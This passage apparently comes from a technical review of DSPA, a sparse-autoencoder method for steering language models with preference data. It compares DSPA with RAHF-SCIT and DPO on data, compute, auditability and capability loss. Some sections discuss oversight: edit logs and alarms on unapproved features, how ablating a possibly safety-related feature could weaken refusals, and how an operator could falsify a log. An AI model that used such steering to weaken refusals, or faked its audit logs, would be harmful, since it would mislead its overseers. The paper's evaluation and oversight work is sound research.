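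The dense directions also worked well with few triples. Their MT-Bench scores on the two larger models were no lower than with the full dataset, and PaLRS built its vectors from only 100 triples. SAE features are therefore not unique in needing little data, although DSPA scored higher than the dense directions on both models.

RAHF-SCIT, which trains weights using 250 triples, had the best AlpacaEval score on all three models. On Qwen3-8B it beat the base model by 10 points and came within about a point of DPO trained on the full dataset. It was less reliable on the smallest model, where its MT-Bench score fell below the base model's and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, dropped from 74.2% to 68.8%.

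All of these scores come from a single sample of 250 triples. Averaging over three rounds of generated answers reduces the noise from generation, but not the noise from which triples were sampled. Repeating the experiment on a few more subsets would have measured that sampling noise with little extra compute.

### How RAHF-SCIT turns steering into weights

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF). SCIT is the version of RAHF that uses a single model and contrastive instruction tuning.

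The first stage teaches a copy of the model what people prefer. Each training example pairs an answer with an instruction. A chosen answer goes with an instruction to write something people would like, and a rejected answer with an instruction to write something they would dislike. For one example the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(P^{+} + \log\frac{e^{P^{+}}}{e^{P^{+}} + e^{P^{-}}}\right),$$

where $P^+$ is the log-probability of the answer under the instruction that fits it, and $P^-$ is the log-probability of the same answer under the opposite instruction. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second equals $\log\sigma(P^+ - P^-)$, which has the same shape as DPO's loss, but DPO compares two answers to one prompt, while SCIT compares one answer under two instructions.

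The trained copy then processes every answer twice, once under each instruction. The answer's tokens are identical both times, so the program can subtract the activations position by position. If a token's activation is (1.0, 2.0) under the favourable instruction and (0.8, 2.1) under the unfavourable one, the difference $\mathbf{v}$ is (0.2, −0.1). Unlike a mean-difference vector, this difference varies with the prompt and the token.

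In the second stage, a LoRA adapter learns to move the original model's activations by $\alpha\mathbf{v}$. Wedgwood and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5, so an original activation of (0.9, 2.0) has a target of (1.9, 1.5). Training minimises the squared distance between the adapted activation and its target. The finished model needs only the adapter, without a special instruction or steering program. A developer can remove the adapter, but it doesn't include a list of the edited features.

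RAHF-SCIT is a strong baseline. Liu and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. RAHF-SCIT won 87.4% of the comparisons and DPO won 83.7%. Human raters preferred RAHF-SCIT's answer to DPO's in 41% of cases, preferred DPO's in 21% and called the rest ties. When Liu and colleagues skipped the explicit preference-learning stage and extracted the vectors directly, scores fell on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. That stage also uses most of the method's compute.

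### Down to 100 triples

On Gemma-2-2B, Wedgwood and colleagues also reduced the number of triples to 100. DSPA's MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady, while RAHF-SCIT's fell sharply. But DSPA only matched the base model with 250 triples, and the base model would score the same with no triples at all, so the steady score is weak evidence that DSPA needs little data. The score may also have held because DSPA's edits are gentle, which limits the harm a poor map can do. Repeating the test on Gemma-2-9B or Qwen3-8B would be more informative, because DSPA improved on the base model there and the test could show whether that gain survives with fewer triples.

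The maps built from 1,000 pairs in PRISM or in LMSYS's Chatbot Arena did about as well as the UltraFeedback map, so the source of the triples seems to matter little. An organisation with about 1,000 comparisons from its own users could therefore expect a usable map. But if the source matters so little, the map may not reflect those users in particular.

Wedgwood and colleagues support the small-sample results with a bound on the sampling error in the map. Let $N_i$ be the number of prompts that open gate $i$, and let $d$ be the number of output features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated density difference in that gate's row is within

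$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d/\delta)}{N_i}}$$

of its true value. For 16,384 features and 95% confidence, $2d/\delta$ is 655,360 and its logarithm is about 13.4. If all 250 prompts open the gate, the bound is $\sqrt{26.8/250} \approx 0.33$.

Density differences lie between −1 and 1, and the ones that matter may be only a few hundredths, as in the toy example with small talk. With 250 prompts, the bound allows an error of up to 0.33, which is much larger than those differences. The bound is 0.52 at 100 prompts, and it exceeds 1 if a gate opens on only a tenth of 250 prompts. Even with 61,000 gated prompts, it is 0.02. The bound is correct but too loose to explain why 250 triples are enough.

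The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst case, in which a feature's density difference swings across the whole range from one triple to the next. If the differences were roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same calculation would give an error of about 0.016 for 250 prompts, 20 times smaller. Wedgwood and colleagues give a second reason. The features DSPA edits most are common conversational signals that are active in many answers, so almost every triple provides some information about them.

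That explanation fits the suspicion that much of the map is the same for all prompts. The shared part of the map is computed from all 250 triples, while the part specific to a gate is computed only from the triples that open it, so it should become unreliable first. If two thirds or more of the gain remains with 250 triples, the shared part may produce most of it. One could check this without generating any answers by building one map from 250 triples and another from 61,000, then counting how many of the 16 features they have in common for each prompt.

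### Operations per triple

The compute comparison uses a standard approximation. For a model with $P$ parameters, reading one token takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training on a token takes about $6P$ operations, because the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. Wedgwood and colleagues assume that the prompt and both answers are each 1,000 tokens long.

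To build the map, DSPA processes the prompt three times and each answer once, for a total of 5,000 tokens. RAHF-SCIT's first stage makes two training passes over each of four examples per triple (two answers, two epochs), at 768 tokens a pass. Its second stage averages about 655 tokens per triple, and each token takes $12P$ of compute because three forward passes accompany every training pass. The table also includes DPO under the same assumptions. It trains on 4,000 tokens, which the starting model also has to process.

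| Method | Calculation per triple | Operations per triple | Relative to DSPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSPA | 5,000 × 2P | 10,000P | 1 |
| DPO, one epoch | 4,000 × 6P + 4,000 × 2P | 32,000P | 3.2 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 6,144 × 6P + 655 × 12P | 44,700P | 4.47 |

Model size cancels out, so the ratios are the same for 2 billion parameters as for 9 billion. They depend on the lengths of the texts and the number of epochs. This calculation uses two epochs for RAHF-SCIT's first stage, but the listed number is 64, which would raise the ratio from 4.47 to about 119.

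For Gemma-2-9B on a single Nvidia H200, building DSPA's map took 46 minutes, while the full RAHF-SCIT procedure took 8 hours and 50 minutes, 11.5 times as long. Peak memory was 33.1 GB for DSPA and 140.8 GB for RAHF-SCIT. The memory saving may matter more to a small laboratory than the time saving, since 140.8 GB nearly fills an H200, while 33.1 GB fits on much cheaper cards.

Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the extra time partly to RAHF-SCIT padding every text to a fixed length. The assumed length of 1,000 tokens probably also contributes. At that length, processing 61,000 triples in 46 minutes would require about $2\times10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly twice an H200's peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. So either the texts were shorter or the timed run used only part of the dataset. If the prompt and the answers averaged 390 tokens each and RAHF-SCIT's padded lengths stayed the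 same, the calculated ratio would also be 11.5.

DSPA could use even less compute. The model's activations on the prompt don't depend on the text that follows, so they are identical in all three readings. A program that stored them would process 3,000 tokens per triple instead of 5,000, which would raise the ratio of DPO's compute to DSPA's from 3.2 to 5.3.

In absolute terms, the saving is small. One epoch of DPO on 61,000 triples takes about $1.6\times10^{19}$ operations for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 11 hours on one H200 running at 40% of its peak. DSPA's map would take a little over 3 hours at the same rate. Using fewer triples saves far more. Building the map from 250 triples takes about 780 times fewer operations than DPO on the whole dataset. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduction lowers DSPA's MT-Bench score by only 0.2 points, but on Qwen3-8B, the model steered with the 250-triple map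 scores 0.83 points lower than the DPO-trained version.

### Who pays for the autoencoders

These figures count only the work done after supervised fine-tuning on HH-RLHF, which is fair because every method in the comparison starts from the fine-tuned model. But they also leave out the work of training the SAEs, and this is unfair to DPO because it doesn't need them.

Training an SAE requires running the language model over a large amount of text and collecting its activations. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a billion tokens, which is a modest amount for this purpose, take about $1.6\times10^{19}$ operations, as much as the whole DPO run. An SAE halfway up the model needs about half of that, since the program can stop at its layer. For a model without public SAEs, DSPA is therefore likely to take more compute than DPO, however little the map needs.

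Wedgwood and colleagues avoided this computation by starting from public SAEs. They then fine-tuned the SAEs for the Gemma models on chosen and rejected dialogues from HH-RLHF, but did not state how many. This step probably took little compute. Collecting the activations from a hundred thousand dialogues of 500 tokens each would take about $8\times10^{17}$ operations, a sixth of the number needed for a map from 61,000 triples. But that is 40 times the number needed for a map from 250 triples, so the omission matters in the restricted-data setting. Because training an SAE requires no labels, 250 is a fair count of the labels used to produce the map, but it omits the dialogues used to fine-tune the SAEs.

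Whether the SAEs need fine-tuning depends on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, the public SAEs did about as well as the fine-tuned ones. On Gemma-2-9B, they fell behind only when DSPA ablated features, as it did in all the main experiments. Fine-tuning seems to gather the preference signal into fewer features. Of the 83 features in the fine-tuned SAE's pool for ablation, 49 were among the 186 in the public SAE's pool. For Qwen3-8B, Wedgwood and colleagues used SAEs that another researcher had released, and DSPA kept a larger share of its gain on that model than on either Gemma model.

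With *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team publicly released 14 groups of SAEs for seven of its models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, with an SAE at every layer. Researchers could now repeat the Qwen3-8B experiment with the output SAE at a late layer to see whether the gap to DPO shrinks. They could also use the larger models to test DSPA beyond 9 billion parameters.

The Qwen team trained these SAEs on pretraining text, and for six of the seven models it used the version without instruction training, so an assistant built on such a model might need the same fine-tuning as Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs are also wider. The one for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features, which would give DSPA's map roughly 4.3 billion entries before the small ones are set to zero, 16 times as many as before. But the Qwen team also uses these SAEs to detect toxic text, compare benchmarks and improve later training.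 Where an SAE already exists for such purposes, it is reasonable not to count the data and compute used to train it as part of DSPA's total.

### The cost of every answer

A DPO-trained model takes no more compute to run than the model it was trained from. DSPA has to run an SAE on every token, so after enough tokens the extra compute equals what it saved in training.

The following estimate is plain arithmetic, not a measurement. DPO needs $22{,}000P$ more operations per triple than DSPA. For 8 billion parameters and 61,000 triples, that is a saving of

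$$22{,}000 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 61{,}000 \approx 1.07\times10^{19}.$$

The residual stream of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers. An encoder with 16,384 features therefore has about 67 million weights, and running it on one token takes about $1.34\times10^{8}$ operations. Decoding the change to at most 16 features adds almost nothing. The break-even point is

$$\frac{1.07\times10^{19}}{1.34\times10^{8}} \approx 80 \text{ billion tokens.}$$

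The break-even point of 80 billion tokens equals 160 million exchanges if a prompt and its answer total 500 tokens. A research group will never reach that number, but a service with 10 million exchanges a day would reach it in 16 days. With an SAE as wide as the one in Qwen-Scope, the break-even point falls to 20 billion tokens.

The estimate probably favors DSPA. The encoder adds less than 1% to the model's operations, but steering can slow a model by more than that because the program has to interrupt the model's computation at every token. If DSPA's overhead were close to the 8–9% of *Control Reinforcement Learning*, the break-even point would come after about 8 billion tokens. A dense vector avoids nearly all of this overhead, since it requires only one addition for each number in the residual stream.

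### Whether DPO needs all its triples

DSPA's saving in data would mean less if DPO could also manage with far fewer triples. There is a theoretical reason to think it might. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, studied which triples determine the final weights. They approximate the model as linear in its weights near the starting point. The total change in the weights is then

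$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i A_i\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i = \int_0^T \sigma(-m_i(t))\,dt.$$

Here $\Phi_i$ is the direction in weight space that most increases the model's preference for the chosen answer in triple $i$, and $m_i$ is the triple's margin, the quantity inside the sigmoid in DPO's loss. $A_i$ adds up how strongly the triple has pulled on the weights during training. At a margin of 0 the pull is 0.5, and at a margin of 4 it is about 0.018, or 28 times weaker. Later updates therefore come mostly from triples the model has not yet learned.

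If training goes on long enough and the model can order every triple correctly, the direction of the change depends only on the triples with the smallest margins. In an experiment with 100 triples, Sasaki and Sato calculated that there are at most 14 such triples for GPT-2 small and at most 11 for GPT-2 medium.

They also trained two larger models on 1,000 triples from UltraFeedback and measured what share of the total pull came from the top tenth of triples. If all triples contributed equally, that share would be 10%.

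| Model | After one epoch | After two epochs | After three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

After three epochs, the average triple in Llama-3-8B's top tenth had influenced training about ten times as much as the average triple outside it. After one epoch, the length of Wedgwood and colleagues' training, the triples still had almost equal influence. A single pass over a large dataset therefore benefits little from the concentration of influence in a small share of triples.

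Sasaki and Sato do not show that DPO needs only a tenth of its data. They do not report a run on the top tenth alone, and the important triples can be identified only after training on all the triples. Some triples may also stay hard because their labels are doubtful. In UltraFeedback the rejected answer can be nearly as good as the chosen one, and a model trained only on such cases might learn mostly noise. Sasaki and Sato also acknowledge that the linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model.

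Other evidence suggests that weight training can start from few labels. SparseRM needed only about 1,000 labelled triples per task, and RAHF-SCIT did well on AlpacaEval with 250. Methods such as *Alignment Data Map* are designed to choose useful preference data before training, which would avoid having to train on the full dataset first.

A comparison with DSPA should therefore include DPO trained for several epochs on a small, well-chosen set. For an 8-billion-parameter model, three epochs on 1,000 triples would take about $8\times10^{17}$ operations, a sixth of the compute needed to build DSPA's map from all 61,000 triples. If the resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained with full DPO, it would do so with less training compute than DSPA with its full map, and it would run without an SAE.

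## What the record of edits reveals

If DPO also works with few triples, efficiency is a weaker reason to choose DSPA, and DSPA's record of edits matters more. As the model writes, a program can save each edited feature's index, its activation and the token where the edit occurred. The developer or an outside auditor can then see exactly what the program did.

Other methods also provide a complete record of their changes. A developer who trains with DPO can get one by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, but nobody can read billions of small numbers. A dense steering vector is also a complete record, and a much shorter one. DSPA's list is more useful only if accurate labels make its entries meaningful to a person, and it explains an answer only if the listed edits caused the wording. Wedgwood and colleagues show that a program can log the edits, but they call the labels approximate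 and warn against treating an edited feature as a complete causal explanation of the text.

### Mostly conversation, rarely safety

For their audit, Wedgwood and colleagues used the output SAE of Gemma-2-9B. They summed each output feature's entries in the conditional-difference map and took the 50 features with the lowest totals and the 50 with the highest. The 50 lowest, a narrower pool than the map's 83 candidates, include every feature that DSPA ablated in its first-turn answers on MT-Bench.

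GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote a short label for each feature and then sorted the labels into categories. "Discourse" covers language used to manage a conversation, such as polite openings, hedges and requests for clarification. "Structure" covers position and formatting, including list markers.

| Category | 50 most ablated | 50 most augmented | 50 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse | 34 | 28 | 15 |
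| Grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The excess of discourse features over the random sample is about four standard errors for ablation and nearly three for augmentation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Only one feature, number 10776, directly concerns safety. GPT-5-mini labelled it "Questions or statements involving illegal or clearly harmful activities", and it ranks second for ablation.

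The map favours common features, which may account for part of this result. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand can't produce an average density difference of several hundredths, however much people care about it. A feature for dangerous medical advice might determine which answer is better in the few triples where it appears and still never reach the top 50. Wedgwood and colleagues expected averaging over many prompts to bring out frequent, reusable signals. They compared the top features with random ones, many of which are probably rare. Random features that are active as often as the top ones would make a better comparison.

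Frequency is probably not the whole explanation. Articles, pronouns and conjunctions are among the most common words in any text, so if the map selected whatever is common, grammatical features should be overrepresented in the two sets, but they are no more frequent there than in the random sample.

### The opening of one blog post

Wedgwood and colleagues also recorded all the edits in two MT-Bench answers and published six moments from them. In one, at the opening of the Hawaii travel blog, the steered model wrote the post instead of beginning with "I would start". At that point the program was ablating feature 6345, labelled "Polite opening phrases that frame what follows", with an activation of 27.66.

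DSPA lowers a feature by a fifth of the largest activation at the token. If the largest activation was 60, DSPA lowered feature 6345 by 12, from 27.66 to 15.66. If it was 139 or more, DSPA removed the feature completely. Readers can't tell how big the edit was because the published excerpt omits the largest activation, which a full log could easily include.

The trace shows that feature 6345 was active and that the program lowered it. It doesn't establish that removing a polite preamble made the model start the task, because the program may have edited up to 15 other features at the same token, and earlier edits may already have changed the text. The researchers also chose the moments by hand from places where the wording changed and an ablated feature was active. They don't report how often the program lowered feature 6345 without any visible effect.

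The same feature appears in the other answer, an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. The program lowered this feature, which is for polite openings, but the email opened more politely. The unsteered model began with "Hi there", and the steered model with "Dear Supervisor, I am reaching out today". Perhaps the feature represents casual politeness, or perhaps another edit changed the greeting.

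A researcher could test whether the edits to feature 6345 caused the change by generating the answer again with the same random seed and every edit except those. If the blog post again began with "I would start", the edits to feature 6345 were necessary for the change. A run with only those edits would test whether they were sufficient. Comparing next-token probabilities where the two texts diverge would be more sensitive than comparing finished answers, because a small effect might change only some samples.

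An overseer who tests features one at a time, or one group at a time, can still underestimate their joint effect. When Ferrao and colleagues disabled their adapter's edits on the 9B model, the preference loss rose by 0.21 without the alignment edits, by 0.75 without the style edits, and by 1.64 without either, well above the 0.96 sum of the separate increases.

### How far to trust the labels

GPT-5-mini wrote each label from snippets of text in which the feature was strongly active. It had instructions to look for overall trends, tolerate some counterexamples and reject a feature only if it was genuinely unsure, which encourage it to give almost any feature a plausible label. The snippets also leave out weak activations, although DSPA edits a feature wherever it is active. No person checked the labels systematically.

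Feature 10776 has different labels in two SAEs. In the SAE that Wedgwood and colleagues fine-tuned on dialogues, it is labelled as the feature for harmful activities. In the public SAE they started from, GPT-5-mini labelled the feature with the same number "Hedging or clarification language expressing uncertainty or confusion". Fine-tuning may have changed what the feature represents, or at least one label may be wrong. Comparing the feature's direction in the two SAEs, and its activations on the same texts, would help distinguish these possibilities.

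This uncertainty matters because the feature is near the top of the ablation list. If the feature represents hedging, lowering it changes the model's style, but if the model uses it to recognise a dangerous request, lowering it could weaken a refusal. An overseer can't tell from the log which is happening.

Labels on the ablation list also resemble labels on the augmentation list.

| Among the 50 most ablated | Among the 50 most augmented |
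|---|---|
| Prefatory phrases that clarify, hedge, or gently frame what follows | Hedging or softening discourse openings before explanations |
| Common opening phrases that ease into an explanation | Openings that begin or continue an explanatory reply |
| Filler phrases used to smooth conversation and request clarification | Clarification and intent-seeking phrases linking questions and follow-ups |
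| Openings of short, direct questions | Concise direct question forms often beginning with wh-words |

Either the features differ in ways that the labels don't capture, or the map separates them partly by chance. Either way, a reader can't tell from the labels alone which kind of hedge people prefer. The ablation list also contains "Clear explanatory or instructional language answering a question", which is odd for a helpful assistant to suppress. One could test the labels by showing people all 100 in random order and asking them to guess which features DSPA lowers. If they were right about half the time, people could learn almost nothing from the labels about what the preference data reward.

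An overseer may also be unable to predict an edit's effect from a feature's label. Feature 3491 has the label "Common everyday words and short phrases spanning many unrelated topics". In the personalization experiment, ablating it made answers more structured by 0.219 on the structure scale, the largest single shift among the five most influential features. Nothing in the label suggests this effect, because the label describes the text in which the feature is active and not how ablating the feature changes the answer.

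Other studies also show the limits of automatic labels. In AxBench, features chosen by their automatic labels detected the named concepts much less accurately than features chosen with labelled examples. Ferrao and colleagues used categories that agreed only partly with human judgements. They trained their early adapters on an SAE that had no labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, then switched to another SAE so that they could analyse the edits.

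Checking DSPA's labels would not take much work. Another language model could be given a label and new snippets, including some where the feature is weakly active or inactive, and predict where the feature is active. With 100 snippets for each of the 50 most ablated features, that is 5,000 predictions, and people could check a small sample. This would test whether the labels describe when features are active, but not what the edits do, which the rerun with one feature left alone would test.

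### Conversational signals and formatting signals

Wedgwood and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Ferrao and colleagues, whose adapter relied mainly on style and formatting features. In the current version of that work, the adapter raised the share of style features among active features from 19% to about 50% on the 2B model and from 12% to about 42% on the 9B model, and it roughly halved the share of alignment features on both. In DSPA's audit, only 6 of the top 100 features belong to the Structure category.

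Some of the difference comes from how the studies define their categories. Ferrao and colleagues count tone as style, so a feature for friendly openings could be style in their study and discourse in DSPA's. The border between discourse and structure is also unclear, since a phrase that opens an answer both begins a conversation and marks a position in the text. In both studies, the edits mostly concern manner rather than ethical concepts. A more precise comparison would require sorting both sets of features with the same instructions.

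The two studies also used different versions of the UltraFeedback preference data. Wedgwood and colleagues used one with answers from many models. Ferrao and colleagues used one in which a reward model had rated the answers, apparently all written by a Llama 3 model, judging by the dataset's name. Two answers by the same model probably share conversational habits, so formatting would be one of the clearer differences between them. When different models write the answers, one may begin with small talk while the other goes straight to the point.

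Differences between the two methods' SAEs and starting models could push the results in the same directions. DSPA edits Gemma-2-9B near its last layer through an SAE fine-tuned on conversations, while the adapter edits layer 12 of an instruction-tuned model through a public SAE. The adapter also learned its edits by minimizing a loss, so it could use any feature that separated the answers, while DSPA only counts how often features occur.

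Researchers could test these explanations without training a language model. They could use the public layer-12 SAE to build DSPA's map for the instruction-tuned model twice, once from each version of UltraFeedback. If formatting features dominated both maps, the likelier cause would be the SAE or the starting model, but if they dominated only the map from the reward model's ratings, it would be the data. Wedgwood and colleagues already have maps from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, but they report only the resulting scores. Listing the top features of those maps would show whether human choices lead to the same conversational edits.

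### Reading the preference data directly

Researchers can also use SAEs to describe a preference dataset before using it to steer or train a model. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses an SAE to split the embedding into concepts. Across six widely used datasets, only 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal. One example, which concerns formatting, is giving a multi-paragraph answer with headers.

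*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) trains an SAE on the differences between the two answers in each pair. Its features include using emojis and answering directly without clarifying questions, so both formatting and conversational manner can appear in such data. It also found that a small number of interpretable features provided most of the explanatory power in seven datasets.

The method distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express. Suppose that in 40% of the pairs only one answer uses emojis, and annotators choose that answer half the time. The annotators then express no preference about emojis, although the dataset could measure one. If no pair differed in emoji use, the dataset could not measure the preference. DSPA's map would contain values near zero in both cases.

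This distinction affects how we should read the single safety feature in DSPA's audit. The annotators may have paid little attention to safety, in which case a developer would change their instructions. Or the two answers may rarely have differed in safety, in which case the developer would add prompts on dangerous topics.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also examines whether a preference depends on the topic. It groups the data by topic and measures, within each group, how strongly the labels favour or disfavour each response concept. It keeps only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data. A user can then check whether a preference for caution, for example, appears only in medical answers, where it is sensible, or everywhere.

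DSPA's map is similar in form, relating prompt features to answer features, but Wedgwood and colleagues don't report a split-half check. An auditor could add one by building two maps from separate halves of the triples. Checking whether each effect has the same sign in both halves would remove only about half of the false findings, because an effect that is pure noise has a 50% chance of matching. Comparing the sizes of the effects in the two halves would remove more.

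### Looking inside a model after weight training

A developer who uses DPO has no list of edited features, but can train an SAE on the finished model and look for changes. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* reports that SAEs took two to three times as many steps to stop improving on preference-trained models as on the original models, and that their reconstruction error remained higher. If this is right, an auditor would understand a preference-trained model less well than the model it came from.

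The study's own measurements give weaker support. The table shows how much of the variation in the activations the SAEs reproduced. KTO and ORPO are other preference training methods.

| Model and training method | Layer before training | Layer after training | Variance explained before | Variance explained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, KTO | 19 | 19 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SimPO | 11 | 11 | 93.3% | 92.7% |
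| Qwen3-4B, KTO | 24 | 24 | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 11 | 13 | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, KTO | 11 | 24 | 93.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ORPO | 11 | 25 | 93.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, DPO | 24 | 22 | 94.1% | 96.9% |

The large drops come from comparing an early layer of the starting model with a late layer of the trained one. Where the layers match, the results differ by less than one percentage point. On Qwen3-4B, most of the preference-trained versions have a better fit than the starting model, though the layer may explain that improvement too.

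The SAE training is another reason for caution. With the stated 200,000 tokens and 2,048 tokens per batch, training would end after about 98 updates, before the planned 100-update learning-rate warmup was complete. The study also gives the SAEs 4,096 features but discusses a feature numbered 15,132, so these settings can't apply to every SAE. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and DPO changed their MT-Bench scores by at most 0.14 points, so the study can't show what happens to SAE fit when DPO changes a model substantially.

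An auditor could instead apply the starting model's SAE to the trained model, which keeps the feature numbers and labels the same. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* did this only for the feature with the highest average activation in each model. That feature still ranked first after all six kinds of preference training, although ORPO greatly reduced its activation in two of the models. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the strongest feature is probably one of the most likely to survive.

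An old SAE also has no feature for anything new the model has learned. A crosscoder, an SAE variant trained on both models' activations, can separate shared features from those specific to one model. Using crosscoders, the study found that most of the starting model's features remained, but roughly 95% of the crosscoders' own features were never active, so they may have missed a lot.

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* checks more directly what a trained model has learned. It trains probes (simple predictors) on sparse features of the model's activations to estimate the feedback signal in those activations, then compares the estimates with the true feedback. A mismatch would suggest that the model learned something other than what the annotators rewarded.

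Steering avoids the problem of a changing model because the weights and the SAE stay fixed. Ferrao and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their adapter but acknowledge that a fixed set of features can't reveal concepts that emerge during training. DSPA has the same advantage. However, the steered model's later layers process edited activations, and the model continues text that the unsteered model might not have written. An auditor of either kind of model therefore has to examine its answers as well as its features.

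### What an overseer could do with the log

The most dependable use of DSPA's log is to check edits against a list of approved features, which does not require labels. An overseer can set an alarm for any edit to a feature that is not on the list. For Gemma-2-9B, the list would have at most 83 features, few enough for a person to study each one. The overseer could leave feature 10776 off the list until someone has established what lowering it does.

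An overseer can also use the log to find patterns that are too weak to notice in single answers. A 500-token answer may contain up to 8,000 edits, too many to read one by one, but a program can count them by topic. If DSPA lowered hedging features more often in medical answers than in travel advice, an overseer could regenerate the medical answers without those edits and count the warnings that return. This check is useful because a change of style can change how certain a claim sounds. The same method could test whether a judge favours style, by checking if its score falls when the hedges return but the facts stay the same.

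A log of style edits can't show whether an answer is true or safe. It records only how the steered computation differs from the unsteered one, so a false claim that the base model would have made anyway adds no entry. Wedgwood and colleagues warn that someone could use the same mechanism to steer a model towards harmful behaviour. A dishonest operator could also falsify the log. An outside auditor would need access to the model, the SAEs and the map to rerun a sample of answers and check that the recorded edits produce the published text.

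## What the edits damage

Editing activations through an SAE can damage a model in two ways. The SAE reproduces each activation imperfectly, so a program that replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction loses information at every token. Lowering a feature also moves the activation along a direction that other parts of the model may use for something else. An auditor who reruns DSPA can confirm which features the program lowered, but can't tell from the log what else the model used them for.

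### The part of the activation that the SAE misses

Suppose an SAE fails to reproduce 20% of the variance in a model's activations. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical length of the error is the square root of that share:

$$\frac{\text{typical length of the error}}{\text{typical length of the mean-centred activation}} = \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45.$$

Replacing each activation with the SAE's output introduces an error even if no features are edited. If the SAE reproduces about 80% of the variance, the error is about 45% as large as the mean-centred activation, which is the activation minus its average over many texts and contains everything that distinguishes one token from another. An SAE that reproduces 94% of the variance still has an error of about 24%. The error is smaller relative to the whole activation. For example, if the average is twice as long as the typical deviation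 from it, the 45% error is only 20% of the whole.

Wedgwood and colleagues avoid this error by adding only the decoded difference to the original activation. Whatever the SAE misses stays in the model, including any part of the unwanted behaviour. Suppose the model represents hedging with a strength of 5 and the SAE's hedging feature reproduces only 4. Setting the feature to zero removes 4 and leaves 1. Replacing the activation would remove all 5, along with everything else the SAE fails to capture.

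In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used 13 public SAEs with different levels of sparsity to make Gemma-2 models refuse disguised harmful requests. Neither an SAE's average number of active features nor its error, measured as the share of variance left unexplained, was reliably related to how much safety the steering gained for a given loss of general ability.

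Their method also leaves the reconstruction error in the activation, which may be why the size of that error mattered so little. They still expect very poor reconstruction to hurt, but think having features for the relevant behaviour matters more. A developer choosing between public SAEs should therefore test them on the intended task instead of picking the one with the lowest error.

### What multiple-choice tests can detect

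Wedgwood and colleagues used five multiple-choice tests to check whether the models had lost abilities. Besides MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, they used ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. The table gives percentage scores for the base models and the two methods built from 250 triples.

| Model and method | MMLU | ARC-Easy | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
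|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 47.9 | 80.4 | 40.2 | 74.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, DSPA | 48.0 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RAHF-SCIT | 45.8 | 78.7 | 40.6 | 68.8 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 60.0 | 83.7 | 45.5 | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DSPA | 60.9 | 83.8 | 45.4 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, RAHF-SCIT | 58.8 | 82.6 | 45.4 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 71.1 | 84.4 | 40.9 | 71.6 | 72.0 |
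| Qwen3-8B, DSPA | 71.1 | 84.3 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, RAHF-SCIT | 71.3 | 84.6 | 48.2 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

DSPA barely changed the models' scores. Its largest loss was 0.7 points on Winogrande with Gemma-2-2B, or about nine of the 1,267 questions, and the loss was the same when DSPA used the full dataset. RAHF-SCIT lost 5.4 points on HellaSwag and 2.1 on MMLU with the same model, and somewhat less with Gemma-2-9B. RAHF-SCIT's losses are too large to be due to chance on tests with thousands of questions.

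These results don't show that weight training in general damages a model more than steering does. RAHF-SCIT raised Qwen3-8B's TruthfulQA score by 7.3 points without lowering its other scores. The losses it caused on the Gemma models may come from repeating the same 250 triples for up to 64 epochs. DPO with the full dataset never lowered a score by more than 1.4 points, and it raised all five scores on Qwen3-8B. On this evidence, DSPA damages the smaller models less than RAHF-SCIT does but has no clear advantage over DPO.

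The multiple-choice tests also missed the damage from static SAE steering, which nearly halved Gemma-2-2B's win rate on AlpacaEval but left all five test scores within 0.7 points of the base model's. Like the version of TruthfulQA in the FSRL experiments, these tests only compare the probabilities of prewritten answers, so stable scores are weak evidence that DSPA does not harm the answers a model writes itself.

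Unlike the maths problems in GSM8K, none of the five tests requires a model to write out several steps. Small losses can accumulate over such steps. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, accuracy falls by 2 points on one-step questions, but from 90% to 74% on problems where ten steps must all be right.

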